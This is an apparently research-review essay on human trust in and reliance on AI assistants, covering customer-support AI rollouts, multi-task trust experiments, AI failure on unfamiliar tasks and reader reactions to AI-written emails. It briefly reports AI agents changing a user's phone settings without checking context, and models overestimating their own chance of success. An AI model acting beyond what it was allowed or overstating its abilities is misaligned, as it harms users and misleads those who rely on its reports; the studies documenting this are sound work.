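The reason for an AI's uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) use house prices to illustrate two possible reasons. An AI may be unsure of a price because similar houses sell for different amounts, or because it has seen few houses like this one. More examples would help only with the second problem. Asrzad and colleagues found that people relied less on the AI when given either explanation, and that randomness in the data reduced reliance more than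 gaps in the AI's knowledge.

An unfamiliar request to a writing assistant is more like the house of a kind the AI has rarely seen. If the insurance result carries over, telling people that the assistant has little experience with such requests would make them somewhat more cautious. Whether that helps depends on which drafts they then reject. Holstein and colleagues note that earlier studies of communicating an AI's uncertainty had mixed results.

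### From choosing a route to sending a reply

Advice on a choice differs from a draft, which limits what these experiments can show about writing. The trip planners had already chosen a route when they saw the AI's recommendation, so they could compare the two. Someone who asks for a draft usually hasn't written a reply to compare it with. But they can keep only part of the draft, so reliance can be a matter of degree, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) points out.

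People may also feel differently about a recommendation and a message that goes out in their name. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least with drafting an email (3.10) and most with giving a recommendation (3.95). Their wish to approve the agent's actions was 4.65 for the email and 2.50 for the recommendation. The researchers attribute this to discomfort with irreversible actions the agent might take without permission. With so few students and one task of each kind, the results are only suggestive, but they don't fit a simple pattern of trust falling as tasks require more subjective judgement, since the recommendation required it too.

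The other difference, as with the forecasting experiments, is that people with uncertain trips were no newer to the task than the others, so the study tested uncertain outcomes rather than novel requests. If low confidence also makes people rely on AI for unfamiliar tasks, a new employee might well accept an AI's answer without checking it, even if the correct answer is easy to find in the staff handbook.

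## Text suggestions for customer support agents

Many customer support agents are new to the job, since by industry estimates about 60 percent leave each year. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company, some of whom received an AI that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents were handling real customers' problems and could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. The AI saved them the most time on moderately rare topics and on topics they had personally handled least. These results show where the AI helped most, which may differ from where agents trusted it most.

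The company sells business software to small firms in the United States, and most of the agents work in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. Each chat went to whichever agent was available, so agents could not choose the topics they knew best.

The AI was based on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. Its developers trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. The developers set it to make no suggestions on topics with too little training data, and even on a normal day, it made none in 30 to 40 percent of chats.

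### A rollout in stages

Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, which only two people taught. The company had also paid for a limited number of licences. To keep enough agents on duty, managers sent members of the same team to different sessions, so some agents had the AI months before their teammates. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent in January 2021.

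Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these delays to estimate the AI's effect. They compared how agents' work changed after they got access with how it changed over the same months for agents without access. For example, if one agent's chats shorten from 43 to 38 minutes after the AI arrives, while those of agents without it shorten from 43 to 42, the method attributes four of the five minutes to the AI.

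Managers chose which agents received the AI, and those agents were solving 2.0 problems per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. The method accounts for lasting differences such as this, but it would overstate the AI's effect if managers favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. A small pilot offers some reassurance, because the company chose its participants at random and the 22 agents who received the AI improved by similar amounts.

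On average, agents with access to the AI solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, and the most skilled fifth showed no clear change.

### Common and rare topics

To compare topics, the researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, describe the subject of 5,000 chats in a few words and group these descriptions into about 50 categories. Gemini then assigned the remaining chats to these categories. The "payroll and taxes" and "account access and management" categories together made up half of all chats, and the 16 most common categories covered about 90 percent.

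With the AI, chats became about 10 percent shorter on the two most common topics, 14 percent shorter on nine moderately rare topics that together made up 15 percent of chats, and 11 percent shorter on the rarest topics, which made up 10 percent of chats.

These categories are imprecise. When three people sorted 100 of the chats by hand, all three agreed on only 30, and at least two agreed on 75. Gemini chose the majority's topic for about two thirds of those 75. Sorting errors usually make groups look more alike than they are, so the true differences between common and rare topics may be somewhat larger.

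A common topic can also include very unusual requests. "Payroll and taxes" would cover both a standard payslip question and a tax problem the agent has never seen. Rare topics don't necessarily take more work, either. The reported savings imply that chats on the rarest topics lasted roughly 36 minutes before agents had the AI, while those on the most common topics lasted 40 to 50 minutes.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also made a comparison that is closer to routine versus novel requests. They ranked topics by how often each agent had handled them, holding constant how common each topic was across the company. With the AI, chats became 15 percent shorter on the topics an agent had handled least and 10 percent shorter on those the agent had handled most. For example, suppose two agents are each asked about deducting child support from an employee's wages. The AI was trained on the same number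 of such chats for both agents, but it saves more time for the one who has rarely handled the topic.

### Where AI is best and where it helps most

The savings rise and then fall as topics become rarer across the company, but they only rise as topics become less familiar to the individual agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this by comparing what the AI can do with what the agent can already do. Suppose we score both from 0 to 100 and treat the difference as the benefit of the AI. The numbers here are invented:

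| Topic | AI | Typical agent | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Moderately rare | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| Very rare | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The AI is best at common topics, where it has the most training data, but it helps less there because even new agents can handle requests such as password resets. The benefit is larger on moderately rare topics, where the AI still has enough examples and agents have little experience. On very rare topics, the AI has too few examples as well.

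On a given topic, the AI's score doesn't fall when the agent is less experienced, so the AI can add more for agents who know less about the topic. An AI that scores 85 adds 10 points for an agent who scores 75 and 30 points for one who scores 55.

The drop for the rarest topics may also be partly due to chats in which the AI made no suggestions. The 11 percent average includes these chats. If they made up half the chats on the rarest topics, and agents saved no time on them, the saving on the other half would be 22 percent. When the AI did make suggestions, they could then have saved more time on the rarest topics than on any others.

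However, agents may have saved time even without suggestions, because they learned from earlier ones. When the AI crashed, agents who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than before they had it. Those who had used it for one month were not much faster. Agents who had followed many suggestions from the start showed this improvement, but those who had followed few did not. Crashes were rare, so these estimates are rough. If agents learn this way, the AI's extra benefit on unfamiliar topics should shrink as the topics become familiar.

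The results by topic cover only the length of chats, because the company recorded the share of problems that agents solved only as a monthly average. A chat can also be short because the agent gave a wrong answer, for example about an international tax treaty. The overall share of problems solved did not fall, but it could have fallen on rare topics, which make up few of the chats.

The system also uses an old model, GPT-3. Newer language models contain much more information about subjects such as tax law before they are given any of a company's chats, so the topics they help with most may be rarer than those GPT-3 helped with most. They would still lack examples of an obscure fault in the company's own software.

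### Who followed the suggestions

Agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average, excluding messages for which the AI suggested nothing. A suggestion counted as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so the figure includes some replies that agents would have written anyway. For example, many agents could have come up with the suggested reply "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" on their own.

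Agents with more than a year of experience initially followed 30 percent of suggestions, compared with 37 percent among those with less than three months. Both groups then followed more, and the difference disappeared within five months. Greater confidence in their own answers could explain why experienced agents initially followed fewer suggestions, but the researchers did not measure confidence or trust. More and less skilled agents followed suggestions at similar rates from the beginning.

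Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the most skilled agents came to rely on the AI too much. These agents increased their use of it as quickly as others did, even though it did not help them solve more problems per hour and slightly reduced both their customers' satisfaction and the share of problems they solved. They may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves. This is harder to notice than following wrong advice, because nothing in the suggestion needs correcting.

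The AI could also get worse if the best agents mostly repeat its suggestions, because it learns from their chats and later versions would have fewer good new answers to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this during the study. Agents who started with later versions improved about as much in their first month as those who started with earlier ones.

The skilled agents may also have had a financial reason to follow suggestions. Managers estimated that 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay came from bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour. The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats per hour with the AI, so they might have earned more by sending adequate replies quickly than by taking longer to write excellent ones.

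The study does not report how often agents followed suggestions on different topics. The time savings cannot fill this gap, because they depend both on how many suggestions agents follow and on how much each one helps. Suppose the saving on a topic is the share of suggestions agents follow multiplied by what they would save if they followed all of them. Two very different patterns would then produce the savings of 10 and 14 percent:

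| | Common topics | Moderately rare topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow more on common topics | 50% × 20% = 10% | 35% × 40% = 14% |
| Agents follow more on rare topics | 20% × 50% = 10% | 56% × 25% = 14% |

Reliance falls as requests become rarer in the first row, as the trust gradient predicts, and rises in the second. The researchers did not report these rates, which would in any case measure only reliance. Reliance can rise without an increase in trust, as it seems to have done among the trip planners.

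### Refunds and repairs at Alibaba

A more recent experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does report use by type of request. It covered 5,940 agents who had worked for less than a year at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents used a suggestion in 21.5 percent of their chats, usually without editing it.

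The last column of the table shows how much more often agents used suggestions for each type of issue than for the "other" category. The estimates compare chats by the same agent.

| Issue | Approximate share of chats | Difference in use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 77% | +1.7 |
| Shipping fee | 14% | +1.9 |
| Exchange | 3% | +1.4 |
| Sending an item again | 2% | +2.1 |
| Repair | 1% | +2.3 |
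| Other | 3% | 0 |

Agents used the AI about as often for repairs as for refunds, although refunds were more than 60 times as common. They used it slightly less for issues classed as "other", which may include the least standard requests. The figures include chats in which the AI made no suggestion, so the lower use may also reflect fewer suggestions.

Differences between agents were much larger. Agents in the lowest fifth by earlier customer ratings used suggestions in 39 percent of chats, compared with 18 percent for those in the highest fifth. But the study is a narrow test of whether trust depends on how predictable the task is. All the chats were about problems with orders, and agents had standard procedures to follow, so even a rare request at Taobao, such as a repair, may not have been novel.

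Ni and colleagues also checked whether the AI's diagnosis matched the issue type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated agents used 40.4 percent of matching suggestions and 37.0 percent of mismatched ones, while the highest-rated agents used 19.7 and 15.5 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that agents used suggestions selectively, but the differences are small. A mismatched suggestion could still contain a useful sentence, and agents who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have recorded it as the issue, so that it counted as a match. Even so, agents do not seem to have been very good at telling which suggestions fitted the problem.

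As at the software company, the best agents seemed to do worse work with the AI. Their customer ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that the AI disrupted these agents' work, since those who used it spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. They doubt that the agents relied on it too much, because these agents used it about half as often as the lowest-rated ones.

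Part of the decline may be unrelated to the AI. Agents who rank highest in one month are partly lucky and tend to score lower the next, while the lowest-ranked tend to improve. Comparing agents with similarly ranked colleagues who lack the AI would remove this effect, but this adjustment may have been incomplete, since the estimated benefit of access for the lowest-rated agents (0.81 points) is nearly identical to the simple change in their average rating (0.80).

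Chats at Taobao became only 1.1 percent shorter when agents had access to the AI, compared with 8.5 percent at the software company. Taobao's agents handle short, fairly standard chats, so they may have needed less help, but the two AI systems also differed.

In August 2024, Alibaba tested a system that divided requests by how standard they were. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that the AI conducted chats about certain standardised issues, while human workers supervised and could take over. These chats made up less than 10 percent of the total, and the workers handled the rest. The company divided the requests according to its judgement of what the AI could do, so the division is weak evidence of how much the workers trusted the AI.

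The AI made service faster, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle. When the AI could not solve a problem, workers who took over usually preserved the quality of service. They were less successful when the system transferred a chat to them because the customer was already frustrated, and they sent fewer messages in those chats.

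## Whether trust carries over from one task to the next

The support agents used one AI for common and rare problems, just as the project manager would use one writing assistant for the quarterly report and the regulatory analysis. The trust gradient depends on people expecting different things from the same assistant for different requests. In experiments, people do this only partly, because what they see on one task also affects what they expect on the next.

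### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. They did each task ten times, and the order of the tasks varied. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be correct 30 percent of the time for grammar, 60 percent for trips and 90 percent for pictures.

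Each time, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had answered themselves. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in their own ability and how likely the AI was to be right next time. The second rating is close to a measure of trust.

People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 points in a simpler analysis. Some of this may reflect personality, since people who generally trust automation gave higher ratings from the start. But the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the new ratings when the analysis left out people's earlier beliefs. Because the researchers varied the order of the tasks, this suggests that experience carries over.

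Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict when the assistant is the same, since someone who sees it answer nine out of ten questions correctly has learned something about its general quality. Whether a carry-over of 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely a real assistant's accuracy on one task is related to its accuracy on another. The experiment cannot show this because the researchers chose the accuracies.

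Within each task, participants learned from the AI's answers, but slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner, whose rating changes after each answer as follows:

change = (outcome − current rating) / (n + t)

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the weight of the person's starting belief, measured in answers. Someone who starts at 70 with n = 9 and sees a wrong first answer should lower their rating by 70/10 = 7 points. Participants moved about half as far, or 3 to 4 points in this example. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because the researchers estimated n from answers to hypothetical questions.

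People probably learn more slowly in ordinary work. A project manager who writes the regulatory analysis without AI never sees how good the AI's draft would have been, so unjustified distrust of AI on novel requests could last a long time.

### Trust, self-confidence and delegation

Participants' ratings of the AI and of their own confidence both predicted whether they would let the AI answer. Holding the other rating constant, rating the AI 10 points higher went with about 21 percent higher odds of delegating, and rating their own confidence 10 points higher went with about 14 percent lower odds. In the earlier example, the project manager's trust in the AI fell by 30 points between the quarterly report and the regulatory analysis. By these estimates, the manager would be equally likely to delegate both tasks if self-confidence also fell by about 37 points, and more likely to delegate the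 analysis if it fell further.

Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main driver of delegation, but their estimates are imprecise enough that giving equal weight to people's beliefs about the AI and about themselves might fit about as well. The two had nearly equal weight in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, in which 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for AI advice. One standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and one standard deviation more self-confidence divided them by about five. Confidence was much less related to how closely people's plans followed the advice they received.

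The estimates also suggest that carry-over alone has a modest effect on behaviour. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate about 54 percent of the time if their expectation were 9 points higher.

### When expectations spread

People infer little about an AI's other abilities from a single answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations for another. They collected almost 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, expectations did not change at all. Participants in the three-task experiment saw ten answers from the same assistant before moving on, which may be why more of their trust carried over.

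Without feedback, even several rounds of advice may not be enough for trust to carry over to the next task. In the event-planning study's second experiment, about half of 300 people received AI advice on their second and third events. The advice raised their confidence in the AI for those events. By the fourth event, which everyone planned without advice, the two groups' confidence in the AI did not clearly differ, although the difference was close to significant (p = 0.068).

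In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 117 people much more feedback. Participants made 60 decisions about whether a human or an AI should solve a maths problem. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems. Humans were right 78 percent of the time on easy problems and 23 percent on hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for hard problems. But when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a black box, only 15 percent did. The AI's success on hard problems seems to have made participants trust it too much on easy ones.

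People can still tell tasks apart when the difference matters to them. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* trusted the same agent less with an email than with checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. A mistake with the assignment could have had worse consequences for them, but they could verify the agent's work before acting on it.

### How trust changes during a writing session

Trust can also change while someone works on a single text. For *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After each exchange with the AI, participants rated from 1 to 7 their trust in it and their confidence that they could finish the essay alone (self-efficacy). Although nobody told participants whether the AI's suggestions were good, their trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per exchange,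 while their self-efficacy fell by 0.115. At those rates, trust minus self-efficacy would increase by about 1.1 points over five exchanges.

Trust was stable for 76.5 percent of participants and rose by at least two points for 15.6 percent, mainly those who had started with low trust. Self-confidence was stable for 56.6 percent, fell by at least two points for 27.5 percent, and fell but recovered for 10.9 percent. Participants whose self-confidence fell asked the AI to edit their text more often than those whose self-confidence was stable. Those whose self-confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose self-confidence stayed low. It is unclear whether asking for edits made people less confident or whether less confident people asked for more edits.

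Park and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so writing the essay, rather than using AI, may have reduced people's confidence. In the second event-planning experiment, self-confidence fell between the first and fourth events whether or not people had received advice. The increase in trust is harder to explain this way. If both changes last, someone who spends the morning on routine replies with AI might start a difficult request that afternoon with more trust in the AI and less confidence in themselves. Nobody in the essay study went on to a second task, so this is only a possibility.

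### Whether novelty predicts failure

If AI makes many more mistakes on novel requests, people are right to trust it less with them. Researchers can test this cleanly in programming by setting the same problem in a familiar or an unfamiliar language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave leading models 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of five obscure languages that rarely appear in training data.

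A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, set the same problems in four of those languages. This time, the AI could run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4, one of the models that had done badly before, solved 99.7 percent. Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, solved 11.3 percent. GPT-5.4 often succeeded by writing a Python program that produced the unfamiliar code. When the researchers did not allow this, it solved 29 of the 80 problems in one language instead of 79.

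Unfamiliarity therefore mattered much less when a strong model could test its work and turn the problem into a familiar one. A writing assistant can check the totals in a quarterly report, but it cannot check a regulatory analysis for omissions by running it like code. Novelty may matter more for such writing than for code, though neither study tested that.

Problems that only look familiar can also cause mistakes. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on new variants of existing maths problems. Accuracy fell by 14.2 points on variants of problems from AIME 2024, a well-known competition, but by only about one point on a harder set that had circulated less. The models had apparently memorised some of the AIME problems. Something similar could happen with a quarterly report if the company has changed how it defines a delayed project. The request would look the same, but last quarter's approach would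 give the wrong answer.

AI systems have also proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, yet they can fail at tasks people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people solved an average of 96.1 percent of a set of visual tasks, such as counting the regions in an image, while the best of six leading models tested in July 2026 solved 10.6 percent. Users therefore cannot reliably judge whether AI will fail at a request by how new or difficult it seems to them.

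### Missing context as another guide

An assistant may also fail because it lacks information about the situation or doesn't use what it has. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 73 percent of the relevant scenarios, across eight models, AI agents changed the settings on a user's phone without checking which of the user's devices was playing the music or video. *π-Bench* (2026) describes personal assistants that treated a message as a standalone request when the task depended on something from an earlier session.

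The reader may lack context too. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), most failed replies relied on information that only the agent had, such as abbreviations it had made up while working. Such a reply can be accurate but useless to the reader. *DoGBench* (2026) suggests that AI-written software documentation sometimes fails similarly, because agents cannot always infer what readers are trying to do.

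*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that giving agents files with information about a software project did not improve their work. The paper examined four tasks that the agents had nearly completed and traced the failures to mistakes in designing or writing the code, rather than to missing facts.

None of these studies shows that missing context predicts errors better than novelty does. *Implicit Intelligence*, for example, examined only failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But missing context would explain why AI can fail at routine requests and succeed at novel ones. An assistant will get the monthly headcount wrong if nobody has told it that a team moved last week. It may easily handle an unexpected request for a customer meeting if it can see everyone's calendar. Novel requests probably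 lack context more often, since nobody has yet written down what matters, and that would justify trusting AI somewhat less with them.

### How well people predict AI's mistakes

People tend to expect AI to do worse on tasks that people find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on maths problems that more people got wrong, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. The accuracy of the model, GPT-3.5, was unrelated to how difficult people found the problems.

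With other tasks, human judgement is more useful. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that people had rated as easier or more feasible to predict, but their own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its likelihood of completing tasks, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete.

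An assistant's explanations may make people more confident without making them much better at predicting what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. They were right 61 percent of the time without explanations and 63 percent with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The sample was small, but a well-argued draft of a regulatory analysis could similarly make a reader overconfident about what the assistant will do next.

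### Too much trust, or too little

Someone who has had months of good routine drafts from an assistant may trust it too much with a request it cannot handle. The three-task experiment makes this plausible, but its participants moved between different kinds of tasks, not from routine requests to novel ones. Indirect support comes from Vafa and colleagues, who used people's judgements to simulate which questions people would give to different models. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because people became overconfident after seeing a few answers. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and people may have learned more about AI's weaknesses since.

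Mistakes on routine work could instead discourage people from using AI where it would help. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers misunderstood the question in a way a person might, while others were less reasonable. 49 percent of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the less reasonable ones. A manager who knows the correct headcount might find a wrong figure similarly unreasonable.

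In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that mistakes on easy tasks make people less willing to use an AI tool than mistakes on hard tasks do. They showed 577 people a tool that made one, three or five mistakes in ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, which paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 23 cents when the mistakes were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

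The number of mistakes mattered more, but people again seemed to react weakly. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept the same success rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five. This comparison is rough because success also depended on the instructions participants wrote for the tool.

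### Less checking of familiar work

People may also check routine drafts less carefully because they expect them to be right. This could be reasonable for any single draft and still let many mistakes through. The following numbers are invented:

| | Routine requests | Novel requests |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per month | 200 | 10 |
| Drafts with a mistake | 4 (2%) | 2 (20%) |
| Share of drafts the user checks carefully | 25% | 90% |
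| Expected number of mistakes sent | 3 | 0.2 |

The assistant is ten times more likely to make a mistake on a novel request than on a routine one. But if careful checks catch every mistake in the replies they cover, nearly all the mistakes that reach a recipient are in routine replies.

The best evidence that AI advice reduces checking comes from the event-planning experiments. The researchers secretly removed important steps from the AI's advice and measured how often people included them anyway. In the first experiment, people who asked for advice included the missing step in 15 percent of their plans, compared with 30 percent for people who declined it. Those who asked may have been worse planners to begin with, but a difference remained when the researchers assigned advice at random. People given advice included 18 percent of the missing steps, compared with 25 percent for people without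 it.

Plans written with advice were still more complete overall, containing 55.5 percent of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5 percent for plans written without it. But the advice also made people less likely to think of the steps it left out.

The event-planning experiments did not compare familiar events with unfamiliar ones, so they do not show that people check familiar work less. The most skilled support agents may have accepted adequate suggestions too readily, but that study did not measure checking either. Familiarity could also help people notice mistakes. In the second event-planning experiment, people more confident in their own planning included more of the missing steps, whether or not they had seen the AI's advice.

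## How readers judge AI-written messages

In experiments, readers usually trust a sender less once they learn that AI wrote the message. Their trust in the sender, which is different from trust in AI, seems to depend more on how personal the message is than on how routine it is.

### Tomatoes, parties and a dead pet

In *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022) asked 147 online workers to imagine receiving 12 emails, all written by humans. Four came from customers with questions about a product, such as whether tomatoes would grow in an apartment in winter. Four invited a friend to a party, and four consoled a friend whose pet had died. A third of the participants read above each email that the sender had written it, a third that the sender had used a smart auto-complete system, and a third that an advanced AI system had written it for the sender.

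For each email, participants answered three questions about the sender's ability, benevolence and integrity. The measure of trust was the average of their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Email | Sender wrote it | Sender used auto-complete | AI wrote it | Drop from sender to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inquiry | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
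| Condolences | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 0.41 |

Liu and colleagues found that trust fell as the AI's supposed role in writing the emails grew. They had also expected people to trust AI-written emails less when the emails were more personal, but people trusted AI-written condolences much more than AI-written product inquiries.

To look for an explanation, the researchers interviewed ten students who had taken the same survey. The students said they had judged the emails by tone and detail, and the condolences had plenty of both, including a memory of the dog playing fetch. One said they "totally forgot" about the AI. Yet when the interviewers asked directly, all ten said using AI for such personal emails would be inappropriate.

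A simpler explanation is that the questions differed between types of email. One question about condolences was whether the sender was really concerned for their friend, while one about product inquiries was whether the customer would buy the product. A reader can find a customer completely honest and still doubt that they will buy anything. The gap between condolences and inquiries also has little to do with AI, since it was slightly larger when people thought the sender had written everything (1.19 points) than when they thought AI had (1.06).

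The drops in the last column are more informative because they compare answers to the same questions. The largest is for condolences, as the researchers had originally expected. But the drops are similar in size, and the test of whether the effect of AI depended on the type of email was not significant (p = 0.118). The estimated effect in that test was actually smaller for personal emails. The study therefore shows that readers trust senders less when they think AI was involved, but not whether trust falls more for personal messages.

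It also predates ChatGPT, when few readers had any experience of AI that could write a convincing letter of condolence.

### Later experiments with different types of message

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions about every type of text. Each of 261 people in Japan read four texts and rated their authors. They were then told that AI had written or edited some share of each text, from 0 to 100 percent, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts.

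Ratings fell more as the AI's supposed share of the writing grew. Trust fell further for letters to friends, such as a thank-you letter, than for descriptive texts, such as an encyclopedia entry or a tutorial. The difference was about a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale for trust, and about half a point for how caring and likeable the author seemed. But ratings of the author's competence fell less for the letters than for the descriptive texts.

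This experiment also roughly compares predictable and less predictable writing. One group of texts explored a question, and included a report on the impact of a new policy, which resembles the regulatory analysis in the email study. If readers also trusted AI less for less predictable writing, AI use should have reduced their trust in the writers of these texts more than in the writers of descriptive ones. There was no significant difference, and the estimate was slightly in the other direction.

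The comments suggest that readers' concerns depended on the type of text. Doubts about the author's credibility or expertise came up 39 times for descriptive texts, 37 times for exploratory ones and only 7 times for letters to friends. Complaints that AI was inappropriate came up 4 times for descriptive texts, 5 times for exploratory ones and 29 times for letters. Readers wondered whether anyone had checked the facts in the informative texts and whether the letter writers meant what they said.

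Participants rated each author twice, which made it fairly obvious what the researchers were studying and may have exaggerated the drops in their ratings. This matters less when comparing types of text, since it applied to all of them.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, suggest why personal messages lose more. On their account, a message is evidence about the sender's character, and AI makes that evidence weaker. They asked 119 people how likely a warm person (W) and a cold person (C) would be to write a particular message, on a scale from 1 to 9, and calculated:

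W / (W + C)

A score of 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence about whether the sender is warm. If people rate W at 6 and C at 2, the score is 0.75. An apology with no mention of AI averaged 0.75, but the average fell to 0.50 when the apology was labeled as written partly with AI's help. For a message blaming the reader, the label raised the score from 0.39 to 0.50, although this change could be due to chance.

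If AI only weakens a message as evidence about the sender, it should not make an unkind message look worse. A second experiment with 280 people supports this. The AI label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth from 5.59 to 4.76 out of 7 for a thank-you message and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. Ratings for bragging and blaming messages rose slightly, but not significantly.

By this logic, an email reporting a monthly headcount figure should lose almost no warmth when AI writes it, because it conveys almost none anyway. The sender could still seem less competent, since the AI label also lowered competence ratings from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four types of message. Participants most often guessed that the sender had needed help finding the right words.

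*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025), from the University of Kent, reports six studies with 3,935 British participants that compared a wider range of tasks. People judged AI users most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for computer code and daily schedules. Predictability does not explain this well, because a programmer may be solving a new problem and many apologies follow a familiar pattern.

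### Congratulations from the manager

A manager's message congratulating a team on reaching its goals is both routine and personal. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) showed each of 1,158 US professionals one of eight scenarios about such a message. The scenarios varied in whether the message came from the participant or their supervisor, and in how much AI had contributed, from light editing to most of the writing.

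*Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 93 percent of participants agreed that the supervisor was the author of a message when AI had helped only a little. Only 25 percent agreed when AI had written most of the message and they could not see the supervisor's instructions to it. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?* reports that 83 percent considered the supervisor sincere with little AI help, compared with 40 to 52 percent with a lot. Participants did not find the heavily AI-written messages less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way.

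Coman and Cardon use "routine" in different ways. In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman warns managers about using AI for "routine communication tasks", which include congratulating a team. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon, drawing on other research, says that workers tolerate AI in routine messages but judge it more harshly in sympathy emails or performance reviews. These statements are compatible if Cardon uses "routine" to mean impersonal. The experiment cannot confirm this because it included only one type of message.

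Participants also judged their own use of AI more leniently than their supervisor's. Cardon thinks people assume that they would read their own message carefully and make sure it sounded like them, but that a manager wouldn't take the time. If so, senders who go by how they feel about using AI for a message are likely to underestimate how much its reader will mind.

### When readers don't know who wrote a message

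All these readers received information about AI that real emails seldom include. Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested what happens without it in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. They showed 647 Americans one of four emails: a thank-you message from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter, or feedback from a colleague. They told one group that the sender had written the email, another that AI had written all of it, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about AI.

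| What readers knew | Average impression of the sender |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| The sender wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either was possible | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

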